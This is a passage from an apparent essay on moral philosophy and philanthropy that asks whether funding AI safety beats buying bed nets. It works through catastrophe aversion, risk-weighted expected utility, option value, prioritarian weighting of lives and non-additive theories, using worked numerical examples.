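The weak point is the estimated fall in risk, which is a judgement about a programme that combines AI work with other measures. They support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the programme as a whole could be worth funding whether the AI work is worthless or the best part of it. On their least favourable assumptions, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

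Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the longtermist one partly because it limits how much a government should spend. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would remove any government that tried. A policy based on citizens' willingness to pay would charge them little more than their own safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley also think such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That claim matters less to a private funder, who doesn't need voters' consent.

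### Why the grant passes one test and fails the other

The example grant easily passes a government test of this kind. It saves an expected 340 of about 340 million Americans. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.4 billion, or 34 times the grant's cost. With the lower value of $7 million and ten years of discounting at 7%, the ratio is still about 12.

Yet the same grant does less good than bed nets would, even though that comparison counts the whole world's population and the American one leaves out 96% of it. The results differ because the two tests compare the grant with different things. A cost-benefit test compares it with what the beneficiaries would pay for it, so a government can use the test to judge whether taxpayers are better off with the programme or with their money back. A philanthropist has already decided to give the $100 million away, so the relevant comparison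 is with the most good it could do elsewhere.

If every life is valued at $10 million, the grant's 8,200 lives would be worth $82 billion, or 820 times its cost, and the nets' 20,000 lives would be worth $200 billion, or 2,000 times their cost. Both are excellent purchases by the government's standard, but the nets are better. The ratio of 34 to 1 is therefore a good argument for public spending on AI safety, but it gives a philanthropist no reason to move money from nets.

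People alive now also have something to lose from caution. In earlier work summarised in his slides, Jones asked what one-off risk of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10% a year. The answer was 33% for people who keep getting substantial satisfaction from extra wealth, but 2% or less for people whose satisfaction levels off sooner. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious group would accept a risk of about 25%, since dying of cancer is as bad for them as dying in an AI catastrophe.

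Funders assessing a safety programme that slows AI down have to count the people who would die while waiting for the cures AI could bring. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence examines this trade-off. Programmes that make AI less dangerous without delaying it avoid it.

### Lives that never begin

Many people would leave future lives out of the sum on principle. The philosopher Jan Narveson described the position as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy seem to have wronged no one. Person-affecting views apply the same reasoning to the people who would never be born because of extinction.

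A person-affecting view can also count people who haven't been born yet. Someone born in 2040 who dies in a catastrophe in 2060 has lost decades of life, and the view can count that loss in full. It ignores only the people who would never exist because of the catastrophe. When the danger is several decades away, a person-affecting funder therefore has less reason to mark down the example grant than a funder who counts only people alive now.

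But it also seems odd to give no weight to future lives, which could contain the love, knowledge and achievement that make present lives worth having. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, considers these competing intuitions evenly matched and looks for an argument that could settle the matter. He defines person-affecting views as those on which creating someone with a good life is, other things being equal, permissible but not required.

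His argument builds on the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice determines who will exist. Suppose someone must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good at welfare level 1, or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful at level 100. Narrow person-affecting views allow either choice, because creating Amy makes nobody worse off. Wide views require creating Bobby.

Thornley tests the narrow views by adding the option of creating both Amy and Bobby, each at level 10. He argues that every verdict a narrow view could then give is hard to believe.

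Suppose someone who could create either Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at level 100 gains a third option, creating both at level 10. If creating Amy alone is still acceptable, the view lets someone reject an outcome that is better for Amy, gives Bobby a good life too and makes them equal. If creating both is acceptable, the view lets someone cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life, which even total utilitarianism forbids. If creating Bobby alone is the only acceptable choice, then adding an option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone. Thornley compares this last result to a diner who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

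Wide views avoid these verdicts but run into problems when someone makes the choices one after another. According to Thornley, whether it is permissible to have a child can then depend on whether the parent could have had a happier child many years earlier, or on whether someone carries out a decision by pulling one lever or two. Neither difference seems morally important.

Defenders of narrow views can best reply by accepting that only Bobby at level 100 is permissible. They can argue that the new possibility matters because it gives Amy a complaint, even though nobody should choose it. When Amy could exist only at level 1, she had no complaint about her life. Once she could have had level 10, creating her at level 1 makes her worse off than she needed to be. Creating both is wrong because of what it does to Bobby, which leaves only creating Bobby alone.

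Thornley objects that Amy's complaint then backfires, since respecting it means she never exists, though she would have had a good life. A defender could answer that some duties do work this way. For example, a couple who know they would neglect a child have a reason not to have one, even if the child's life would still be worth living.

But the reply has awkward results in other cases. Parents of twins can always make one twin slightly better off by giving less attention to the other, so each twin could complain about any division. If complaints count against having children and good lives don't count in favour, the parents should have neither twin. A narrow view needs to limit which complaints matter, and the reply includes no such limit.

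In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham describes a person-affecting account that he says solves the non-identity problem and several of Parfit's other puzzles. Thornley classes it as a wide view, so his argument about successive choices applies to it.

If Thornley is right, creating good lives counts for something, but his argument doesn't establish how much. The example grant saves 11,800 fewer present people than the nets, but on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate it also makes 100 million future lives possible in expectation. If humanity would otherwise last as long as that estimate assumes, the grant does as much good as the nets even if a future life counts for only about one 8,500th as much as a present one.

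## Giving large losses more than proportional weight

A funder who counts only the living could still prefer the example grant, which saves 8,200 lives in expectation, to nets, which save 20,000, by holding that losing everyone is more than eight billion times as bad as losing one person. This catastrophe aversion needs a rule under which badness grows faster than the harm. The rule can make each further loss of total welfare count for more than the last, or it can give extra weight to the probabilities of bad outcomes.

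### A curved scale of value

If value is a concave function of welfare, each extra unit of welfare adds less value than the one before, so each further unit lost takes away more. For example, suppose the value of a world is the square root of its total welfare. A world of 100 people with one unit each is then worth 10. If 19 people die, the remaining 81 units are worth 9, so the loss is 1. If all 100 die, the loss is 10, which is ten times as bad even though only about five times as many people die.

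The same curve makes a funder averse to risk. An even chance of saving all 100 people or nobody has an average value of 5. Saving 36 people for certain is worth 6, so the funder would choose that instead.

Applying the square root to everyone now alive makes extinction twice as bad per person as a small loss. The grant is then worth 16,400 lives, still fewer than the 20,000 from nets. It is worth more than the nets only on a sharper curve, where doubling the world's welfare makes the world at most about a third better.

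Even that result depends on what the total includes. If it also included 100 billion past lives, each as good as a present one, extinction would no longer bring the total near zero. The square root would then make extinction only 2% worse per person than a small loss.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) takes this dependence further. When extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, the standard axioms of rational choice require a utility scale with a top and a bottom. He suggests an S-shaped curve that flattens towards both ends. Someone using it is cautious if the world as a whole is good and inclined to gamble if it is bad. Whether to be risk-averse about human survival could then depend partly on how much suffering there is on other planets.

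Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens the longtermist case, because preventing catastrophes reduces risk. On a curved scale, this is true only if extinction is fairly unlikely. Suppose the total is 100 trillion lives if humanity survives this century, and 10 billion if it dies out near the century's end. On a plain sum, the grant does 5,000 times as much good as the nets. On the square root, it does 9,000 times as much if the risk of extinction is 0.1%, but only about 900 times as much if the risk is 10%. The square root favours the grant less than the plain sum does once the risk is above about 1%. This is because a child saved by a net adds 100 times as much value in the world that ends early, which contains so little other welfare.

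### More weight on the worst cases

The philosopher Lara Buchak explains risk aversion differently, with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve offers her 49 new species for certain, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The gamble averages 50 species, yet choosing the 49 seems reasonable. A curved scale can't explain the choice, because the hundredth bird pleases her as much as the first.

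Buchak's theory starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes, this gives

value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where *p* is the probability of the better one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25 species, and Sheila takes the 49.

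Squaring shrinks a 50% chance, but it magnifies small changes close to certainty. If the grant raises humanity's chance of survival from 99.9% to 99.9001%, the square of that chance rises by almost two in a million, which again makes the grant worth about 16,400 lives. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Raising probabilities to a power of about 2.6 gives the worse half that much weight and makes the grant worth roughly 21,000 lives. So if a funder counts only people alive today, the grant beats the nets only when the funder's caution is close to the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable.

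### A future worse than extinction

Extinction is the worst outcome in all these calculations. Pettigrew adds a worse one, in which humanity survives for a billion years and most people live in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. He then considers a donation to a charity that works for a long, happy future. One unit of value is a year of life at its very best.

| Future | Value | Probability | Change from the donation (chances in 10 billion) |
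|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 |
| Middling | 10¹³ | Almost 1 | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 |

Ordinary expected value favours the donation. But if *r* raises probabilities to any power above 1.5, Pettigrew finds that doing nothing is better, and that giving to a charity that promotes a painless end to humanity is better still. A power of 1.5 isn't extreme, since it would lead Sheila to swap her even chance of 100 species for a certain 36.

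The happy future counts for little because it is improbable. At a power of 1.5, a small rise in its one-in-a-million chance gets only 0.15% of the normal weight, while a small rise in the chance of misery gets 150%.

The result also depends heavily on how the donation changes the probabilities. Pettigrew makes the happy future a thousand times as probable as the miserable one, but assumes that the donation raises its probability by only three times as much. He argues that efforts to secure a long, happy future may secure only its length, and that bad actors could use safety research as a blueprint. But if averting extinction led to the other three futures in proportion to their probabilities, the miserable future would follow about one time in a billion, for an expected loss of 10¹⁰. That is a thousandth of the value of the middling future, which would nearly always follow, and no reasonable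 degree of caution would reverse the comparison.

In another version of the model, Mogensen gives the miserable future a probability of one in 10 million and the middling one a value of only 10¹¹. The expected loss from misery is then 10¹², ten times the value of a middling future. Survival is worth less than extinction at any power above about 1.38.

Whether caution supports preventing extinction therefore depends on how bad the worst future would be, multiplied by the chance that it would follow if extinction were averted. Greaves and MacAskill are right that it does if that product is well below the value of an ordinary future. If the product is well above that value, strong enough caution counts against survival, because it gives less weight to the unlikely happy futures that might have made up for the misery.

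### Whether caution favours hastening extinction

A funder who accepts the more pessimistic numbers still has better options than hastening extinction. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out that someone who fears a miserable future can work directly to prevent it, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. However risk-averse the funder is, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it raises the chance of a good future than if it raises the chance of extinction. An AI safety programme that made such totalitarianism less likely would shift probability towards a good future.

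They also doubt that anyone could end humanity painlessly. Voluntary childlessness would need everybody to take part, so the realistic routes are war, severe climate change and reckless AI development. Any of these could leave survivors in misery.

Extinction is not a safe outcome either. Mogensen observes that a misaligned AI system that caused it might go on to use advanced technology in ways that are harder to predict than human choices. He also shows that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can reverse the conclusion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that life elsewhere adds up to vast suffering, a 20% chance that it adds up to vast happiness, and a 60% chance that there is none. Every choice on Earth then carries risk, and survival ranks above extinction in his version of the model even when *r* raises probabilities to the power of 21.

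But this reply also removes much of the extra weight that helped the grant. When *r* squares probabilities, the same three-way uncertainty cuts the weight on a small fall in extinction risk from 2 to 1.44. A finer spread of possibilities would bring it closer to 1, the weight it has under ordinary expected value.

Pettigrew also argues that a decision that could harm others should follow the risk attitudes of the people it affects, with extra weight for the cautious. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must choose between going on and turning back, and cannot consult the others. If three of the eight would turn back and five would go on, he thinks she should turn back. Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change* makes a related case for putting more weight on the worse consequences of climate policy. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, even a funder who doesn't mind risk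 would have to be cautious on behalf of future generations.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. Such a duty would also allow a doctor to perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how the patient feels about risk. Future people raise another difficulty, because choices made now can affect both who will exist and how cautious they will be. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Mogensen concludes that no known way of combining people's attitudes both respects them and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

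If these objections succeed, a risk-neutral funder need not adopt other people's caution. In a later version of his paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Pettigrew notes that many readers will reject the moral premises that lead to hastening extinction instead of accepting that conclusion, and he remains agnostic.

### Losses that nobody can undo

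Extinction is irreversible, which might seem to justify giving it extra weight whatever a funder's attitude to risk. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why even someone who cares only about expected value should be careful with irreversible choices. In Arrow and Fisher's example, a natural area can't be brought back once development has destroyed it, so leaving it alone lets people decide whether to build when they know more about its value. Option value is the benefit of being able to act on what one learns later.

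Suppose a country can adopt a powerful technology now or in ten years. Adopting it now brings a gain of 5 in the first decade. After that, the technology will bring either a gain of 100 or a loss of 80, with equal probability, and by then everyone will know which.

| Choice | First decade | Later, if it turns out well | Later, if it turns out badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 5 | 100 | −80 | 15 |
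| Adopt now, with a way back | 5 | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The country should adopt the technology now if it can reverse the decision later, and wait if it can't. Being unable to reverse adoption reduces its value by 40, entirely because the country can't act on what it learns in the first decade. If it learned nothing in that decade, adopting now would be worth 15 whether or not the decision could be reversed.

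With the same numbers, a premium for extinction can count a loss twice. Suppose extinction is worth zero and humanity, if it survives, will wait and then decide. A funder who values that future at 50 has already included the 40 that comes from learning and should not add it again. A funder who values the future at only 10, assuming that humanity will adopt the technology later whatever it learns, should add the 40. Greaves and MacAskill assume that future lives will go well on average, so their estimates need little correction from such a premium.

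Option value also depends on whether people can act on what they learn. If they could reverse only a quarter of bad outcomes, the option would be worth 10 rather than 40. People enslaved by an oligarchy might know exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to escape. Option value is therefore smallest in the futures that add most to the risk that survival turns out badly.

The permanence of extinction by itself gives a funder who counts only people alive today little reason to add weight to it, because a child's death from malaria is just as irreversible for that child. Bostrom's point that people today may be mistaken about what is valuable has some force for this funder, since later generations might conclude that their own existence mattered. But the natural way to allow for that is to give future lives some weight now.

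Funders can also keep their options open. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that someone unsure how to improve the far future could pay for research into the question, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. Waiting is only worthwhile if it will still be possible to prevent the catastrophe later.

A funder who uses Buchak's theory can't assume that keeping options open is worthwhile. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, one of them humanity's, whose civilisations will both become dystopias, with a probability of 30%, or utopias, with a probability of 70%. A dystopia is worth −100, a utopia 100 and an empty planet zero. If *r* squares probabilities, the gamble on each planet is worth less than zero, so humanity would choose to end its own civilisation. It could do so now, or first wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it also stop civilisation from arising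 on the other planet.

Waiting gives humanity an extra option that it would want to use, yet it lowers the plan's value from −2 to −15.5. This happens because the added middling outcome reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

### What the public wants

Whatever philosophers conclude, most of the evidence suggests that citizens do not want their governments to give large losses extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies that asked people to make risky choices affecting other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, only three show catastrophe aversion. Another 13 show the opposite, a preference for running the risk of many deaths at once, and three are mixed.

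In the best-known design, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. Under the first, 400 people die for certain. The second carries a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everybody does. When the results were described as deaths, 78% of participants chose the gamble, but when the same results were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. Another psychologist, Baruch Fischhoff, used the wording about deaths with different numbers and probabilities, and at least 70% chose the gamble every time.

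These answers are weak evidence about existential catastrophe. Most of the studies described risks to fewer than 1,000 people, all the choices were hypothetical, and participants usually didn't have to consider costs. The reversal between deaths and lives saved also suggests that many people had no settled view about how deaths should be distributed.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered much larger losses, comparing a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. He argued that the rare disaster deserves priority because 200 million deaths would harm society more than a million times as much as 200 would. He worried that people would give it the lowest priority, since they tend to neglect unlikely dangers. Rheinberger and Treich list his results among those that go against catastrophe aversion.

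There may be reasons other than neglect for preferring that deaths come together. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if a family of four must fly and knows that one of four planes is defective, they should all take the same plane. Each person's risk is the same either way, but flying together almost removes the chance that some will have to mourn the others. Fairness can also be a reason, since Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for equal exposure to risk conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, so Schelling's argument doesn't support giving it extra weight.

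For a 2019 paper, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put versions of Parfit's comparison to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most participants didn't consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors. More did when asked to think about the long-term consequences, or when told that the future would otherwise be extremely good. This suggests that when people treat extinction as a special case, they are thinking of the future it would prevent, which is a reason to count future lives rather than to give large death tolls extra weight.

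## Giving priority to the worse off and the value of future lives

Prioritarianism favours the worse off, and people in the far future may be much better off than the children whom bed nets save today. It therefore weakens the case for making a good future better. But it only slightly reduces the value of preventing extinction, and it strengthens the case for preventing AI catastrophes that would leave people alive and miserable.

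### The prioritarian formula

Total prioritarianism converts each person's lifetime welfare *w* into a moral value *f*(*w*) and adds up the results:

value of an outcome = sum of *f*(*w*) over everyone who ever lives

The function always rises, because it is better for a person to be better off. It is concave, so benefits to the worse off count for more. Since *f*(0) is zero, adding a life that is neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.

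Total prioritarianism applies a concave function to the welfare of each life separately, so a death counts the same whether one person dies or a billion do. One form of catastrophe aversion instead applies a concave function to the world's total welfare.

A simple function with the right shape is

*f*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−*w*/50)

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Suppose a long and happy life has a lifetime welfare of 100. An extra point of welfare then counts 7.4 times as much for someone at 0 as for someone at 100. The scale and the function are only illustrations, but they make it possible to compare particular lives.

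| Lifetime welfare | −100 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 36 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral value | −6.389 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.259 | 0.513 | 0.865 | 0.889 |

### Why a life that never begins keeps its weight

Suppose a net saves a small child, who then grows up in poverty with a lifetime welfare of 36 instead of 5, a gain of 31. For a utilitarian, a future life at 100 is worth 3.2 times as much as that gain. Under the worked function, the future life is worth 0.865 and the child's gain 0.418, so giving priority to the worse off lowers the ratio by about a third, to 2.1.

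The effect is small because a life that never begins starts from zero, below even the child who dies. A future person who reaches 100 also gains the whole stretch from 5 to 36, which the formula weights just as highly. So a new life at 100 must count for more than the child's gain on any function that always rises and assigns zero a value of zero. Making the function in the worked example more sharply curved doesn't reverse the comparison, since the ratio never falls below about 1.6.

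On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the example grant makes 100 million future lives possible in expectation, while nets save 20,000 children. With these welfare figures, the grant does about 16,000 times as much good as the nets for a utilitarian and about 10,000 times as much on the worked function. (The earlier figure of 5,000 treated a future life and a saved child's life as equally valuable.)

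### Better futures and worse ones

Giving priority to the worse off means that gains to people who would be well off anyway count for much less. Raising someone from 100 to 110 points counts about one seventh as much as raising someone from 5 to 15.

Giving priority to the worse off can weaken the argument that a funder should improve the future rather than secure it. In MacAskill's example, making the future as good as possible gained 36 times as much as removing all risk to it. Suppose the best future is ten times as good as the expected one because each life in it has a wellbeing of 1,000 rather than 100. Under the worked function, removing the risk then does 1.6 times as much good as achieving the best future. But if the best future is ten times as good because ten times as many people live in it, giving priority to the worse off doesn't change the comparison.

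The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, uses the same feature to answer a common worry about counting future people equally, which is that the present generation would have to impoverish itself for them. He imagines two generations of equal size. The first can consume a stock of resources or invest some of it for the second, and each person's welfare is proportional to consumption. A utilitarian would have the first generation invest everything. Adler's preferred functions, known as Atkinson functions, include a parameter that sets the strength of priority. If invested resources grow tenfold, his formula gives these results:

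| Priority parameter | 0 (utilitarian) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock the first generation keeps | 0% | 9% | 50% | 76% | 91% |

At 91%, both generations consume the same amount. But the model assumes that the second generation will exist whatever happens. Giving priority to the worse off limits what people must give up to make rich descendants richer. It places a much weaker limit on what they must give up to ensure that they have descendants at all, because the value of those lives is counted from zero.

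The curve is steeper below zero. With the function used in the example, a life at −100 is 7.4 times as bad as a life at +100 is good. Mogensen points out that any total prioritarian must give bad lives more weight than equally good ones, and must therefore be more pessimistic about the future than a total utilitarian. He describes this as a weak form of the asymmetry that many people see in having children, where a possible child's misery seems a stronger reason against having it than equal happiness would be for having it.

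He distinguishes it from the claim that suffering is worse than happiness is good, which he thinks is best understood as a claim about how well one person's life goes. A funder who accepts both claims would first give suffering extra weight when estimating each person's lifetime welfare, and then apply the prioritarian function, which gives extra weight to people whose lifetime welfare is low.

Greaves and MacAskill say only briefly that their case survives if a funder applies priority to final outcomes. The worked function gives a way to test that. Suppose 100 trillion people would otherwise live at a welfare level of 100, and an AI catastrophe changes their future in one of these ways:

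| Their future after the catastrophe | Loss on a plain sum | Loss on the worked function |
|---|---|---|
| They never exist | 100 trillion good lives | 100 trillion good lives |
| They live at 50 | 50 trillion | 27 trillion |
| They live at −100 | 200 trillion | 839 trillion |

Their claim holds easily for extinction. For an AI regime that only halves people's welfare, giving priority to the worse off reduces the calculated loss by nearly half, but the loss is still enormous. Preventing a regime that makes everyone miserable becomes four times as important relative to preventing extinction. So a prioritarian funder has a strong reason to ask whether an AI safety programme would prevent such a future.

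The same weighting can count against survival. If there is a 5% chance that humanity's future consists of lives at −100 rather than 100, the value of preventing extinction falls by 10% for a utilitarian and by 42% on the worked function. The example grant would still do about 6,000 times as much good as the nets. But survival would be worth nothing on the worked function if the chance of misery reached 12%, and nothing to a utilitarian if it reached 50%.

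### Counting people who may never exist

These calculations treat never existing as equivalent to a life at zero, which not every prioritarian accepts. Adler bases priority on fairness between people, who have stronger or weaker grounds for preferring one outcome to another. This approach is person-affecting, so he has to explain how extinction could be worse for people who never exist.

One response is to ignore anyone who exists in only one of the outcomes under comparison. Adler shows that this makes the ranking go round in a circle. In a simplified version of his example, Henry exists in all three outcomes and Jane in only two:

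| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Jane | Never exists | 1 | 4 |

If Jane doesn't count when A is one of the options, B is better than A, because Henry has 6 in B and 5 in A. C is better than B, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. But A is better than C, because Henry has 5 in A and 4 in C. A funder with this ranking could keep moving to a better outcome and end up back at the start.

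Adler tentatively suggests asking whether a fully informed person, thinking only of their own interests, would rather live Jane's life or not exist at all. If they would choose the life, it counts as better for Jane than never existing, and she gets zero in the outcome where she doesn't exist. He concedes that the idea might fail under closer study. The philosopher John Broome, for example, denies that a life can be better for someone than never existing.

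A funder who rejects Adler's step could still add up *f*(*w*) on the impersonal ground that good lives make the world better. Alternatively, the funder could give priority to the worse off only when the same people will exist whatever happens. Stroppa notes in *The Monstrous Conclusion* that Parfit meant priority to apply only in such cases. The funder could then use it to rank benefits to people alive today, but not to judge how bad extinction would be.

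Adler also rejects giving less weight to people because they are born later. Suppose a clinic can implant Jim's embryo now or freeze it for 60 years, and his life would be equally good either way. If the delay doesn't change anyone else's welfare, it leaves no one worse off. Under a discount based on date of birth, the world with the later birth would still count as worse.

### Where zero lies

Since a new life counts from zero, the result depends on which lives are neither good nor bad. Adler identifies these lives by comparing a life with non-existence. Broome asks at what quality of life it would be neither better nor worse to go on living, and defines a neutral life as one spent constantly at that level. The two methods may give different answers.

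Suppose the illustrative scale puts zero 30 points too low. The future life then falls from 100 to 70, and the saved child goes from −25 to 6 rather than from 5 to 36. The future life and the child's gain now count almost equally. This makes little difference to the case for the grant, because the grant makes 5,000 future lives possible for every child the nets would save. Moving zero matters much more if most future lives would be mediocre. A life at 10 on the old scale is at −20 on the new one, so it subtracts 0.49 from the total instead of adding 0.18.

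Total prioritarianism can also favour a mediocre future because more people live in it. Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, there is a better and larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this, and Adler shows that total prioritarianism needs an even smaller population to reach it. For a utilitarian, it takes more than 100 people at a welfare level of 1 to outweigh one person at 100, but 44 are enough for a prioritarian using the worked function.

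The ways to avoid the repugnant conclusion have their own problems. A funder could average the moral value of lives instead of adding it up, but then adding miserable people could improve a world in which everyone else is even more miserable. Or a new life could count in favour of an outcome only if it is above some critical level higher than zero, but then a large enough population of people with lives slightly worth living could be worse than a population of people in misery. Adler thinks the best solution may be to keep the total and accept the repugnant conclusion, since each of the extra people would be a little better off for existing.

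### What depends on the choice of function

Economists often use the Atkinson functions that Adler favours. They are convenient when everyone will exist and have a positive level of welfare, but some do not work for extinction. When the priority parameter is 0.5, moral value is proportional to the square root of welfare, and a new life at 100 counts 2.7 times as much as saving the child. When the parameter is 1, moral value is the logarithm of welfare, which is undefined at zero. When it is 2, each life contributes −1 divided by its welfare, so each additional happy person lowers the total.

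Adler leaves this problem unsolved. The functions also fail for lives with wellbeing below zero, where they either are undefined or lose the shape needed to give priority to the worse off. A funder therefore can't use them, as they stand, to compare an empty future with a miserable one.

The worked function can be evaluated at every level, but it caps the moral value of any life at 1. Stroppa defends a cap because most theories without one imply what the paper calls the Monstrous Conclusion. This says that for any population, however large and happy, a population of one person with a sufficiently wonderful life would be better. With the worked function, two people at level 50 have a combined value of 1.26, which is more than any single life could have.

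The drawback is that some people become so well off that no further benefit to them, however large, matters more than a small benefit to someone else. In the worked example, one extra point for a person at 5 counts for more than any gain for a person already at 205. Stroppa accepts this because prioritarians without a ceiling already have to accept something similar. If, at every level of welfare, they would give up even a small fraction of a benefit to direct it to someone much worse off, repeating that choice can lead them to give up any amount.

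A ceiling also affects the comparison between securing the future and improving it. If a square root replaces the worked function, making MacAskill's future as good as possible gains nearly nine times as much as removing the risk. Giving priority to the worse off therefore doesn't always put survival first, and in that example it does so only if very high welfare adds very little.

The extra weight on misery also depends on the function. Any concave function that matches the worked one above zero makes a life at −100 at least 2.3 times as bad as a life at +100 is good. But the worked function has no floor, and its weight on misery grows very quickly. One life at −500 outweighs about 22,000 lives at the ceiling. If a future might contain minds capable of such suffering, its value could depend mostly on the number of those minds.

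### Before or after the outcome is known

A prioritarian can apply *f* before or after averaging over the probabilities. The ex post version uses *f* to calculate the moral value of each possible outcome, then averages those values, weighted by probability. The ex ante version calculates each person's expected welfare, then applies *f* to it. Adler uses the ex post version but acknowledges that others disagree.

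Suppose one person has a welfare of 50, and a treatment offers an even chance of 84 or 20. The treatment gives an average welfare of 52, but its average moral value is 0.57, compared with 0.63 for staying at 50. An ex post prioritarian would therefore refuse the treatment, even though it improves the person's prospects and affects nobody else.

The ex ante version allows the treatment but has a similar problem when choices come in sequence. Suppose Alice and Bob are both at 50, and a policy would raise one of them to 84 and lower the other to 20, with a coin toss deciding which. Before the toss, the policy gives each of them an expected welfare of 52. After the toss, everyone knows who would lose, and an ex ante prioritarian would cancel the policy because 50 each has more moral value than 84 and 20. Anyone who follows the view at every step therefore leaves both people with worse prospects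 than they could have had.

If never existing counts as zero welfare, an ex ante prioritarian ranks distant futures almost exactly as a total utilitarian would. Small changes in when children are conceived determine who is born, so any particular possible person in the distant future has a minute chance of existing, and their expected welfare is close to zero. The worked function is almost a straight line near zero, so the extra weight on misery disappears.

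Children alive today have much better prospects than possible people, since most survive even without a bed net. If a child's expected welfare is about 35, each point of welfare the child gains gets roughly half the weight of a point for a possible person. A future life with a welfare of 100 then counts about 6.5 times as much as saving a child, compared with 3.2 times under utilitarianism. So if never existing counts as zero welfare, the ex ante version favours the example grant even more strongly than a plain sum of welfare does. If people can't have a level of welfare in outcomes where they never exist, their prospects are undefined, and the ex ante formula gives no answer about extinction.

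### Theories that don't add up lives

Giving priority to the worse off leaves extinction with so much weight partly because each future life adds its own amount to the total. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) calls theories with this structure additive. Total utilitarianism and total prioritarianism are both additive. On a non-additive theory, the difference a life makes also depends on who else exists.

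Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, is the simplest non-additive theory. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, on a scale where 2 is a very good life. A funder could either raise them all to 2 or create a large number of new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian would create the new people if there were enough of them, but an average utilitarian would always help the existing people, because adding people at 1.5 can't raise the average above 1.5.

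The size of the future can still matter under average utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the theory behaves like an additive one when enough other beings exist whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose there are a billion such beings with an average welfare of zero. Adding 1,000 people at 2 raises the overall average by about two millionths, and adding 2,000 raises it by about twice as much. Each new life counts for the amount by which its welfare exceeds the average of the unaffected beings.

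They prove a similar result for many theories that value equality. When the background population is large and fixed, a person's effect on inequality depends almost entirely on that person's own welfare, so these theories come to agree with a form of prioritarianism. But the function need not give zero to a neutral life. On one of these theories, the value of a new life is measured from a level set by the welfare of the unaffected beings. If that level were 30 on the scale used earlier, a new life at 100 would count for about as much as saving the child.

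The unaffected population is probably very large. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even if each animal counts in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, past mammals are equivalent to about 20 trillion humans. If there is life elsewhere, nearly all of it is too far away for people to affect.

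To show how much this matters, Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people who could each have a welfare of 1.5, or accept a welfare of 1 to make an existential catastrophe less likely. If humanity survives, 10¹⁷ people will each have a welfare of 2. They assume a 50% chance of survival without this sacrifice, and an average welfare of zero among the unaffected beings. The last two columns apply their results to the example grant's one-in-a-million reduction in risk.

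| Unaffected beings | Fall in risk needed to justify the sacrifice | Value of the example grant, in points of welfare for people alive now | Multiple of the value of nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| 10 trillion | 1 in 8,000 | 40 million | About 3,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 40 million | 200 billion | About 16 million |

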